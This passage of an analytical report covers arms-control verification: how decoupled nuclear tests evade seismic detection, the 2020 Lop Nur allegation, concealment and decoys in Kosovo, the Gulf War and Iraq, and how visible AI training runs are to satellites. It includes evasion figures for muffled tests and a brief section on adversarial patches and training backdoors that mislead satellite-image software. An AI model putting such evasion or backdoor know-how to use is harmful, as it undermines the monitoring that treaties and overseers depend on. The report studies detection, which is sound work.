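| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Magnitude | No cavity | Cavity in salt | Cavity in hard rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional networks | 10% | 2.2 | 6 | 400 | 100–200 |
| Regional networks | 90% | 2.8 | 20 | 1,600 | 400–900 |
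| International network, much of the northern hemisphere | 10% | 3.0 | 40 | 2,500 | 700–1,400 |
| International network, much of the northern hemisphere | 90% | 3.4 | 90 | 6,200 | 1,700–3,600 |

The salt column assumes a 70-fold reduction, which nobody has achieved with a bomb larger than Sterling. The hard-rock column assumes a 20- to 40-fold reduction. That range comes from chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons, because no country is known to have tried a fully decoupled nuclear test in hard rock. The larger yields in both columns are therefore extrapolations.

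The CTBTO itself claims less, saying that its network can currently identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. That is probably a cautious figure for the whole world, including places where seismic waves travel poorly. But Kitov also found that the organisation's catalogue for a large area around Lop Nur is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, equivalent to roughly 350 tonnes without a cavity. Routine processing there seems to miss many events that it should find according to the 2007 estimates.

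Some of these events can be recovered from the recordings. Kitov used waveform cross-correlation, in which a computer searches for signals that closely match those of an earlier event in the same place. He reports that this can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. It works best where there are good earlier recordings. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report in which two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory thought that recordings of past tests might let the network detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites. A new site would have no such recordings.

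### What makes a secret test difficult

The main practical problem is the size of the cavity, because its volume has to grow in proportion to the yield. A 1-kiloton test at a depth of 1 km needs a sphere about 25 metres in radius, or about 65,000 cubic metres. In granite, that means digging out and disposing of roughly 170,000 tonnes of rock. At Lop Nur, satellite images show terraces of mined rock below the tunnel entrances. According to *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (Ashtakala, 2026), the terraces could help analysts estimate the volume of the tunnels, including any space for decoupling.

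A long tunnel is easier to dig than a spherical cavity, but it weakens seismic waves less. According to Kitov, tunnel-like cavities weakened the waves from chemical explosions by a factor of about 5 to 10.

Salt is easier to remove because engineers can dissolve it with water. But each cubic metre of salt takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water, and engineers also have to dispose of the brine. Suitable salt is also scarce, and the Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites have no thick deposits. Using a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion would avoid the digging, but that explosion must have been at least 14 times larger than the test the cavity can fully decouple. All the Soviet cavities big enough for a one-kiloton test are in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, at known places with few earthquakes, so even a weak signal from one would attract attention.

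Radioactive gas might reveal the test even if the seismic waves did not. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through cracks over days or weeks. The heat and shock of an ordinary test help seal the surrounding rock, but a decoupled test leaves existing cracks open. Detecting the gas takes some luck, because the wind may carry it past the stations. Factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, so detecting it does not prove that a test took place.

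A cavity also hides a test less well from nearby stations. The 70-fold reduction applies to low-frequency waves. For a 1-kiloton explosion, the reduction drops to about 30-fold at 15 cycles a second and 10-fold at 25. In regions that carry waves well, nearby stations often record frequencies up to 20 cycles a second.

A state cannot be sure in advance how well it will muffle a test. If it planned for a 70-fold reduction in the seismic signal but got only a 15-fold reduction, roughly what the Soviets got at Azgir, a 1-kiloton test would have a magnitude of about 3.3 instead of 2.6, and the international network might well detect it. Developing a new weapon also usually takes several tests, and a 90% chance of hiding each one means a 73% chance of hiding all of them if there are three.

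A state could also test in a mining area and pass the explosion off as a mine blast. But mines usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence, which seismologists can distinguish from a single explosion. The National Research Council judged that this disguise could hide a test of no more than 10 to 50 tonnes.

The 2012 study concluded overall that evasion was credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and for at most a few hundred tonnes at well-monitored sites. A 2002 study had put the limit at 1 or 2 kilotons. The seismologists on the 2012 study went further and rejected the idea that countries of concern to the United States could secretly conduct decoupled tests of between 1 and 10 kilotons. Other specialists had proposed that large cavities could hide explosions much larger than a kiloton. There has been no fully decoupled test of that size to settle the disagreement, but the result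 at Azgir favours the seismologists' view.

Even these limits leave a gap for a treaty that bans every explosion. Tests with yields of a few kilograms are essentially impossible to detect from a distance, with or without a cavity. The National Academies study found little military advantage in tests below one tonne. But Liang, citing the same study, writes that tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help a state improve some weapon designs.

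### Did China hide a test in 2020?

On 6 February 2026, US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons. He said one test took place on 22 June 2020 and that China had used decoupling to hide its activities. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

The CTBTO said the same day that its network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China called the accusation groundless. Its foreign ministry said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

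On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9.18 a.m. Universal Time. It said it could not determine their cause from this data alone. The coordinates it gave are about 60 km apart and, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), well over 100 km from the test site. Positions calculated from such weak signals can be badly wrong, so this distance may not be strong evidence against the American account.

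NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, also found a signal from the region. The signal's P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the evidence comes from only one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

Larger events near Lop Nur are easier to identify as earthquakes or explosions. Seismologists detected one of magnitude 4.8 in February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. The waves of the 2020 event were about a hundred times weaker.

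The size of the 2020 signal fits the American claim, but only loosely. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about 20 tonnes without a cavity, while NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes. If a cavity in hard rock had made the waves 20 to 40 times weaker, the real yield would have been between 60 and 800 tonnes. But a small earthquake would fit the magnitude equally well. A weak signal can't count against an accusation that includes decoupling, so the accusation needs other evidence to support it, such as radioactive gas or signs of a large cavity.

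Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, found that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the allegation. Kitov searched three days of recordings from a wide area around the site and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at times of day that suggested mining or other industry. A computer had picked out all 30, and analysts had not yet reviewed them.

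If the test-ban treaty were in force, other members could ask for an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. The treaty sets no yearly quota of the kind Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over, but at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection. An inspection soon after the event might have found radioactive gas, but after almost six years the gases that inspectors look for would have decayed.

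The United States has since studied what a decoupled test looks like. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated the method China had allegedly used.

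## How much does concealment reduce the accuracy of verification?

Concealment makes both kinds of verification error more likely. When a state hides a weapon well, the detection probability falls, and a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of compliance. When it puts out decoys, the false alarm rate rises, and the verifier wastes time on innocent sites or accuses a state that has complied. The effect is easy to calculate from these two rates, but governments rarely know them, so the better evidence comes from cases where somebody later checked the sensor data, mainly the 1991 Gulf War, the 1999 Kosovo war and Iraq after 2003.

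### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a banned missile site. Among 100 such rivals, about 20 would have a site. A search that catches 90% of violations would expose 18 of them and find nothing in the other 82 states, two of which have a site. If the government searches and finds nothing, it should therefore lower its estimate from 20% to 2/82, or 2.4%. If concealment lowers the detection probability to 50%, the search would expose only ten sites and find nothing in 90 states, ten of which have a site, so the estimate would fall only to 11%.

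If s is the suspicion before the search and d is the detection probability, the suspicion after an empty search is:

s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)]

This leaves out false alarms, which make little difference here. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the 2.4% becomes 2.6%.

The 90% in this example is close to what real verifiers aim for. According to Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the IAEA's detection target for significant diversions of nuclear material is about 90%, and the CTBTO aims to detect at least 90% of 1-kiloton explosions.

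A verifier may not know that concealment has lowered its detection probability. If a government still believes its search catches 90% of violations, then after finding nothing it will put the chance of a violation at 2.4% when it should be 11%. The American analysts who trusted CORONA in 1968 ran this risk.

SIPRI distinguishes between the instrument, the target and the processing of the data, and a hider needs to interfere with only one of them. To find a site, a satellite has to photograph it, something has to show in the picture, and an analyst has to recognise it. If each step succeeds 96.5% of the time, all three succeed about 90% of the time. If a cover lowers the chance that something shows in the picture to 54%, the total falls to about 50%, even though the other two steps are as reliable as before.

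Searching again helps if the searches are independent. In the example, the probability that a hidden site exists falls to 5.9% after two empty searches that each had a 50% chance of finding it, and to 3% after three. But a roof that hid the site from the first search will also hide it from a second search with the same sensor, so repeating the search may add almost no information.

### How decoys multiply false leads

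Suppose that 10,000 sites could hold a banned weapon and only one does. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the verifier flags about 100 innocent sites, and with a rate of 5% it flags about 500. Even if the search has a 90% chance of flagging the illegal site, a flagged site picked at random has less than a 1% chance of being the illegal one at the lower false alarm rate, and less than a 0.2% chance at the higher rate.

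At the eighteen visits a year that each side made under New START, inspectors would need more than five years to visit 100 of these leads and almost 28 years to visit 500. A verifier would therefore look more closely with other sensors before asking for any visit. If a second, independent check clears 99% of the innocent sites and keeps the illegal one 90% of the time, only about one of 100 false leads remains, and the illegal site has an 81% chance of surviving both checks.

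To raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, a state has to make about 400 more innocent sites look suspicious. It could afford to do this with inflatable tanks, but fake buildings would cost much more. Decoys can also lower the detection probability, because a verifier with 500 leads and time to check only 100 has to ignore the weaker ones, which may include the real site.

### Why several sensors can fail together

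Verifiers usually combine methods. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one of them detects a site is:

1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)…

Each p is one method's detection probability, and the product is the chance that all of them miss a violation. Three methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%.

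False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the three methods flags 1% of innocent sites, and the verifier follows up every flag, it will investigate almost 300 false alarms among 10,000 sites. Following up only when at least two methods agree would reduce that to about three, but the verifier would again catch only 50% of violations.

The formula overstates the verifier's chances when one act of concealment defeats several sensors. A tunnel hides equipment from cameras, infrared sensors and radar all at once. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of hiding a site well. Each of three sensors would detect a well-hidden site 20% of the time and a badly hidden one 70% of the time. On average, each sensor still catches half of all sites, so the formula gives 87.5% for the three together. The true figure is 78%:

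0.6 × (1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>) = 0.78

The chance of missing the site is 22%, not 12.5%. In the extreme case, where good concealment defeats all three sensors and bad concealment defeats none, adding sensors gives no benefit.

In 1999, Yugoslav soldiers fooled both ordinary and infrared cameras with imitation tanks. They built the tanks from wood and plastic sheeting and put pans of water inside some of them. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the water warmed in the sun and helped the decoys give off heat like real tanks. A NATO crew that switched from an ordinary camera to an infrared one might therefore have become more confident that a decoy was real.

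Hiding from one sensor can also expose a state to a different sensor. For example, a decoupled nuclear test may let more radioactive gas escape. A verifier gains most from adding a sensor that the existing concealment does not affect, even if that sensor is rather weak by itself.

### Claimed and confirmed hits in Kosovo

From March to June 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make its forces leave Kosovo. Pilots reported hitting many tanks and guns there. Investigators later tried to verify the claims on the ground, which makes Kosovo an unusually well-documented test of what airborne sensors had seen. Even so, the answers differ enormously. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out four counts of the equipment that NATO hit:

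| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence leaders, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO survey, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The NATO survey started from 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Its team visited 429 places in Kosovo and found 26 wrecks. Of the rest, The Independent reported that NATO classified 67 as strikes supported by other sources, 19 as duplicate reports, nine as hits on decoys, and 60 as unconfirmed. So NATO accepted 51% of the reported strikes but found wrecks for only 14%.

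The number of wrecks is a minimum count of the vehicles destroyed, because the Yugoslav army had until 20 June to leave and deployed about a hundred heavy transporters to remove its tanks. The survey team started work in early July. General John Corley, who led the assessment, said that armies normally clear damaged equipment from a battlefield, but the inspectors found no drag marks from vehicles being hauled away.

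*Newsweek* accused NATO of inflating its figures. *Newsweek* reporter John Barry wrote in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that Corley's team could make a case for only 77 tanks, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes it had first logged as multiple hits. The magazine's own article, by Rebecca Grant, who had been an Air Force consultant on the campaign, defended the survey as strict. The Yugoslav army also had an interest in its own low figure. It had claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, which Grant rejects.

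Grant's best argument is that NATO required a second source for each hit and so threw out nearly half of the pilots' reports. But the second source could be cockpit video, and a decoy good enough to fool the pilot might well fool someone watching the video too, so the two sources were not always independent.

It is therefore hard to know how many of the targets were decoys. The nine that NATO identified are 5% of the reported tank strikes. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 38%, and some of the confirmed strikes could have hit decoys too. The Los Angeles Times wrote that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were clearly decoys. A pilot who flew in the campaign recalled for NDU Press (2019) that decoys became more common as the war went on, which suggests that the Yugoslav army thought they worked.

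### Hunting Scud launchers in 1991

Decoys had been a worse problem in the Gulf War. Iraq fired 40 Scud missiles at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, many from launchers on trucks. American early-warning satellites could detect the heat of each launch, but aircraft struggled to find the launchers.

Coalition aircrews reported hitting about 100 mobile Scud launchers. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, the Air Force's post-war survey concluded that most of these targets, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or other objects that looked like Scuds to the sensors.

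The hunt may still have been useful. Iraq launched an average of five missiles a day in the first ten days of the war and about one a day in the remaining 33. The U.S. Department of Defense (1996) attributes the drop to the intensity of the hunt. That is plausible, since a crew that expects aircraft overhead has less time to set up and fire. But Iraq might also have been saving missiles, and the drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right. If the Department is right, a search can restrict what a state does with hidden weapons even when it finds none of them.

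### Why war is only a rough guide to treaties

A treaty verifier usually has more time than a pilot, who has to decide quickly, often from high altitude, whether a shape on the ground is a tank. The verifier can usually wait for another picture and compare it with older ones. It can also question the other government and perhaps send inspectors. Such checks would probably have exposed many of the decoys that drew bombs in Kosovo, as they exposed the painted aircraft at Russian bases.

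A false alarm is also more serious for a verifier than for a pilot. Bombing a plywood tank is a fairly minor mistake, so a pilot can attack doubtful targets. A false accusation may damage a treaty, so a verifier will normally demand better evidence and will therefore miss more violations.

The wartime figures give the share of reported hits that were real, so they don't measure detection probability either. Working out how many tanks NATO missed would require knowing how many were in Kosovo and which ones the sensors had detected at some point.

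War makes the searcher's job easier in some respects. NATO and the coalition already knew that the tanks and missiles existed, and they could fly over the area. A verifier may not know whether there is anything to find, and normally can't fly aircraft over the other country. The hider also has more time in peacetime to build a tunnel or an ordinary-looking factory. Kosovo and the Scud hunt therefore show that decoys can make a count of targets badly wrong, but they don't show how much decoys would lower a treaty's detection rate.

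### Software that reads satellite images

Image-recognition software can sort through more satellite images than analysts have time to examine, and pick out a few for them to look at. The software then becomes another target for deception. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) describes threats to such software. The research it cites includes work on patterned patches meant to defeat aerial detection, and on *backdoors*, where somebody tampers with a program's training so that a particular mark makes it give the wrong answer.

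These attacks exploit the way the software learns to associate patterns of pixels with labels such as "aircraft" or "truck". Some changes to the pixels can alter the label even though a person would hardly notice them. The zebra stripes on Russian trucks are a cruder attempt to alter the label.

An attack that works on an image file may fail on a real vehicle. Paint on a truck has to fool the program from different angles and in different light, and the pattern has to be large enough to see from orbit. At a resolution of 3 metres, a whole truck covers only a few pixels and any fine pattern on it disappears. Painted patterns are probably more of a threat to nearby drones than to satellites that survey wide areas. Backdoors avoid the resolution limit if the mark that triggers them is large, but they require access to the program or its training data.

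The usual measure of image-recognition software, the share of images it labels correctly, is a poor guide for verification. If one site in 10,000 were illegal, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. A useful test must report the detection probability and the false alarm rate separately, for disguised objects as well as ordinary ones. Suppose a program finds 95% of launchers in normal pictures but only 60% of those with a disguise. A verifier who relied on the 95% figure would overestimate the chance of finding a disguised launcher.

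People can find some of the hidden sites the program missed by examining a random sample of the images it cleared, but a sample will rarely include one. Analysts would probably learn more by disguising their own vehicles and checking whether the program still finds them.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in Iraq, where they took signs of concealment as evidence of weapons that did not exist. In October 2002 they reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had resumed making chemical weapons, and that it probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States and its allies invaded the following March.

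The Iraq Survey Group, an official team that searched the country afterwards, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991 and had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why the intelligence had been wrong. Its *Case Study*, published in March 2005, blamed poor intelligence collection and analysts who relied too much on assumptions. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements.

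The calutrons were part of the reason for the mistake. In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected an organised programme. Inspectors then uncovered one. After that surprise, some analysts treated information that contradicted their view of Iraq as a sign that it was still hiding things. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* describes this as overcompensation for underestimating Iraq in the 1980s.

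For example, when Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most of the agencies thought they were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The commission wrote that the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were most likely for 81-mm rockets.

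This reasoning was wrong because a search that finds nothing should not raise suspicion. Such a result is at least as likely in a country without weapons as in one that hides them well. Even if concealment is perfect, so that d is zero, a suspicion of 20% stays at 20% after the search. In December 2002 the CIA reported low confidence in its ability to monitor Iraq's chemical programme because of Iraqi secrecy and deception. That was a good reason to be unsure whether the programme existed, but it wasn't evidence that it did.

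Obstruction is separate evidence that can reasonably raise suspicion, but how much depends on how often compliant states also obstruct inspectors. If violators do so 90% of the time and compliant states 10% of the time, obstruction raises a 20% suspicion of a violation to 69%. If compliant states instead do so 60% of the time, perhaps to protect other secrets or to look stronger than they are, the suspicion rises only to 27%. American officials knew that Saddam Hussein had deceived inspectors throughout the 1990s. According to the National Security Archive, they assumed that he was hiding weapons rather than the lack of them.

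Iraq's records did not account for every Scud, so the agencies similarly concluded in their October 2002 estimate that it had kept a secret force of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had kept none after 1991. Gaps in an inventory are weak evidence of hidden missiles, because poor records, wartime losses and secret destruction can also leave such gaps.

Satellite pictures misled analysts assessing Iraq's chemical weapons. The pictures showed tanker trucks at ammunition depots, of a distinctive type that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. From March 2002 the analysts saw these trucks more often and inferred that Iraq was moving large amounts of chemical weapons, so it must have restarted production. But US satellites had begun photographing more suspect sites that month, and the amount of imagery collected on Iraq's suspected weapons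 programmes more than doubled over 2001 and 2002. At the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the most important sites, analysts had no regular earlier pictures to compare with the new ones. The apparent increase in trucks may have come, at least in part, from taking more photographs.

A verifier can avoid this by comparing sightings per picture instead of total sightings. If the trucks appear in 10% of pictures, an analyst will see them ten times in 100 pictures and twenty times in 200, even if nothing on the ground has changed. The commission suggested that the trucks could have been there to supply water or fight fires.

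The commission also criticised the agencies for building one judgement on another without passing on the uncertainty at each step. The analysts took the trucks as evidence of chemical weapons, the number of trucks as evidence that the weapons were deployed with the army, and the deployment as evidence of new production. If each inference had an 80% chance of being right given that the previous one was right, the conclusion would have had a 51% chance of being right, assuming the number of trucks had really increased.

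Evidence from people did not provide the independent check it seemed to. Almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His stories also made some chemical weapons analysts more confident that Iraq had a chemical programme, because a country hiding one programme seemed more likely to be hiding another. The president's daily intelligence briefings repeated reports on the same subject, which made the claims seem confirmed even when the reports all came from a single source. In the formula for combining methods, ten reports from one person should count as one method.

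UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. According to the Arms Control Association, they reported before the invasion that they had found no evidence of stockpiles or revived programmes, although they could not account for some of Iraq's old weapons. Their failure to find such evidence should have lowered suspicion at least somewhat, since they could go inside buildings that satellites could only photograph.

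The WMD Commission thought it sensible, given Iraq's history, for analysts to suspect that the country could still make chemical weapons. It faulted them for letting that suspicion turn into a presumption that Iraq had to disprove. A verifier can guard against this by writing down, before a search, what result would lower its suspicion and by how much.

### A model of hiding against detection

Allison and Herzog tried to estimate how the balance between hiders and verifiers might change over the next ten years. They ask whether AI and other technologies will make secret nuclear weapons programmes easier to run and hide. They call their model a way of structuring the problem, not a prediction.

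The model gives hiders and detectors each a score. Detectors start at 50 and hiders at 20. The difference, called the Relative Advantage Index (RAI), is the hider's score minus the detector's, so it starts at −30. The detection probability is:

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e<sup>0.4 × RAI</sup>)

The 0.1 means that a secret programme always has at least a 10% chance of discovery, however good its concealment. The formula gives these results:

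| RAI | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| −30 | almost 100% |
| −5 | 89% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +5 | 21% |
| +30 | 10% |

Allison and Herzog also print a simpler version without the 10% minimum. It gives a detection probability of 50% when the two scores are equal, as they intend. But one of its signs is reversed, so detection becomes more likely as the hider's advantage grows. The version above corrects the sign.

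A more serious problem is how the model represents today's verification. Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the curve to match the IAEA's 90% target. But at their starting point, where detectors lead by 30 points, the formula makes detection almost certain. It gives 90% only once that lead has shrunk to about five points. The probability of detection then collapses as detectors lose another ten points. Nothing in the history of secret weapons programmes shows that verification fails so suddenly, and Iraq hid its calutrons for nine years when detectors supposedly had the advantage.

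In the model, states start an average of one secret programme every twenty years. If concealment technologies double in capability every three years, the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years is 16%. If they double every seven months, it is 33%. The chance that any state starts a programme in that time is 39%, so in the faster case most secret programmes go undetected.

Large early investments in detection cut the risk from 16% to 0.3% in the slow case, but only from 33% to 32% in the fast case. If states also become more willing to try when they think they can hide, the risk in the fast case rises to 76% without the investments and 59% with them. The investments help more under this assumption because they delay the point at which hiding looks safe.

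These percentages depend on scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog assumed. One of their claims also conflicts with their formula. They say that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. The formula multiplies the risk by one minus that minimum, so the change would reduce it by only about 6%.

Investing in sensors early is probably better than investing late, since a programme that goes undetected before the upgrade may stay hidden. But the model has no separate false alarm rate, so it leaves out decoys and cannot distinguish a verifier with better sensors from one that accuses more innocent states.

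## How visible is a large AI training run if nobody hides it?

A large training run takes place in a data centre, which satellites can photograph. The cooling and power equipment around the building gives a rough idea of how much computing the site can do. But satellite images don't show what the data centre is being used for. The computers might be training a new model, answering users' questions with an existing one, or doing work unrelated to AI.

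The evidence comes mostly from commercial data centres, whose owners often announce them and file public permits. A verifier would probably do worse against an owner who wanted to hide one.

### What a training run needs

In a training run, thousands of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, each process part of the data, exchange results over a network, then start the next step together. The network itself requires a lot of equipment. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, describe a reference design with 292 switches for 8,192 chips. Copper cables between racks reach only about 3 metres and the usual optical cables about 50, so builders pack the racks close together.

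The run also needs people nearby. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Fixing a fault often means unplugging a part by hand, cleaning it and plugging it back in.

An H100 chip draws about 0.7 kW, and the rest of its server and the network roughly double that. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, while Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW. That is 1.3 to 1.5 kW per chip, before cooling. Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building. According to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, liquid-cooled data centres use a coolant to carry heat from the chips to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

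### How big is a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations?

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The run then takes:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

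The developer can use many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer:

| Length of run | H100s needed | Power, without cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 125–145 MW |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 42–48 MW |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 21–24 MW |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 10–12 MW |

The total energy is about the same in every row, at about 90 to 104 gigawatt-hours. A developer that spreads training over a longer period therefore needs a much smaller site, though the verifier also has more time to find it.

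Smaller runs need proportionally less. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 3,200 chips and 4 to 5 MW for 90 days, and one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 320 chips and less than half a megawatt. These sizes matter because proposals for an AI agreement differ widely in the size limit they would set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, another at 10<sup>25</sup>, and two at 10<sup>27</sup>.

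The power figures depend heavily on the number format used in training. The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's peak for 16-bit calculations. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most of the largest runs now probably use 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. A developer who reached 40% of that higher peak would need only 16,000 H100s for 90 days, and half the power.

The power a run needs also depends on the type of chip. Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, gets about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents from 824 MW, or 0.8 kW each. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gets about 81,000 from 170 MW, or 2.1 kW each, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The 90-day run would therefore draw about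 26 MW on chips like those in Abilene and about 67 MW on chips like Huawei's. A country without access to the most efficient chips would have to run a more conspicuous site. However, Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold increase in computing per watt each year, which would halve the power needed for a given run about every 18 months.

### What satellites cannot tell

By late November 2026 the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. At the assumed efficiency, the whole site could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about two days. Spread over 90 days, the same run would occupy about 2% of the site, and Colossus 2 would look the same from above with or without it. Verifying a limit on training therefore requires more than finding the building, which may be the easier part at the biggest sites.

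Even telling AI data centres from ordinary ones is hard. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a statistical model for identifying AI sites from their power capacity, cooling type, size and rack density. The model could rank sites for closer study but could not firmly classify them as AI or non-AI. It relied on public disclosures, and satellites can't measure some of the features it used, such as rack density.

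Heat sensors can show whether a site is running. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that records heat in patches as small as 3.5 metres across, finer than the 10 metres that SIPRI estimated as the best possible in 1985. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of satellites could observe a site up to 20 times a day. But heat readings reveal little about what the site is computing, because a chip gives off much the same heat per unit of electricity whatever it is calculating.

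A power meter at the site might distinguish training from other work, because training's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle of about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detects this cycle in simulated data.

### How researchers measure a data centre from above

Epoch AI runs a public survey of large AI data centres. Its researchers usually start with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for a Meta one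 in Ohio.

A data centre can look like a warehouse, so Epoch AI's researchers look around it for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful for estimating its size. The researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that estimates how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW.

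The cooling towers in Omaha can each remove about 30 MW of heat, so two might be enough for the 90-day run. If the run used air-cooled chillers of about 1 MW each, it would need around 50, which would be easier to notice. Either way, the equipment would be outdoors beside a fairly modest building. Koopmanschap and Barten put the floor area for 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 2,000 square metres, so 32,000 would need perhaps 6,400 square metres, a little less than a football pitch.

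To estimate computing capacity from cooling, Epoch AI first estimates *IT power*, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and then divides it by the power needed for each chip. Permits help with the first step because companies in the United States usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the generators' number and capacity. For each building at Abilene, the researchers had six estimates of total power from different sources, between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Many countries publish much less, so a verifier there would depend more on the images.

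The estimates are good but not exact. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, but its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites. That range somewhat understates the model's error, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit those sites. They also estimate that their figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site that actually drew 45 MW, that means an estimate between 32 and 63 MW.

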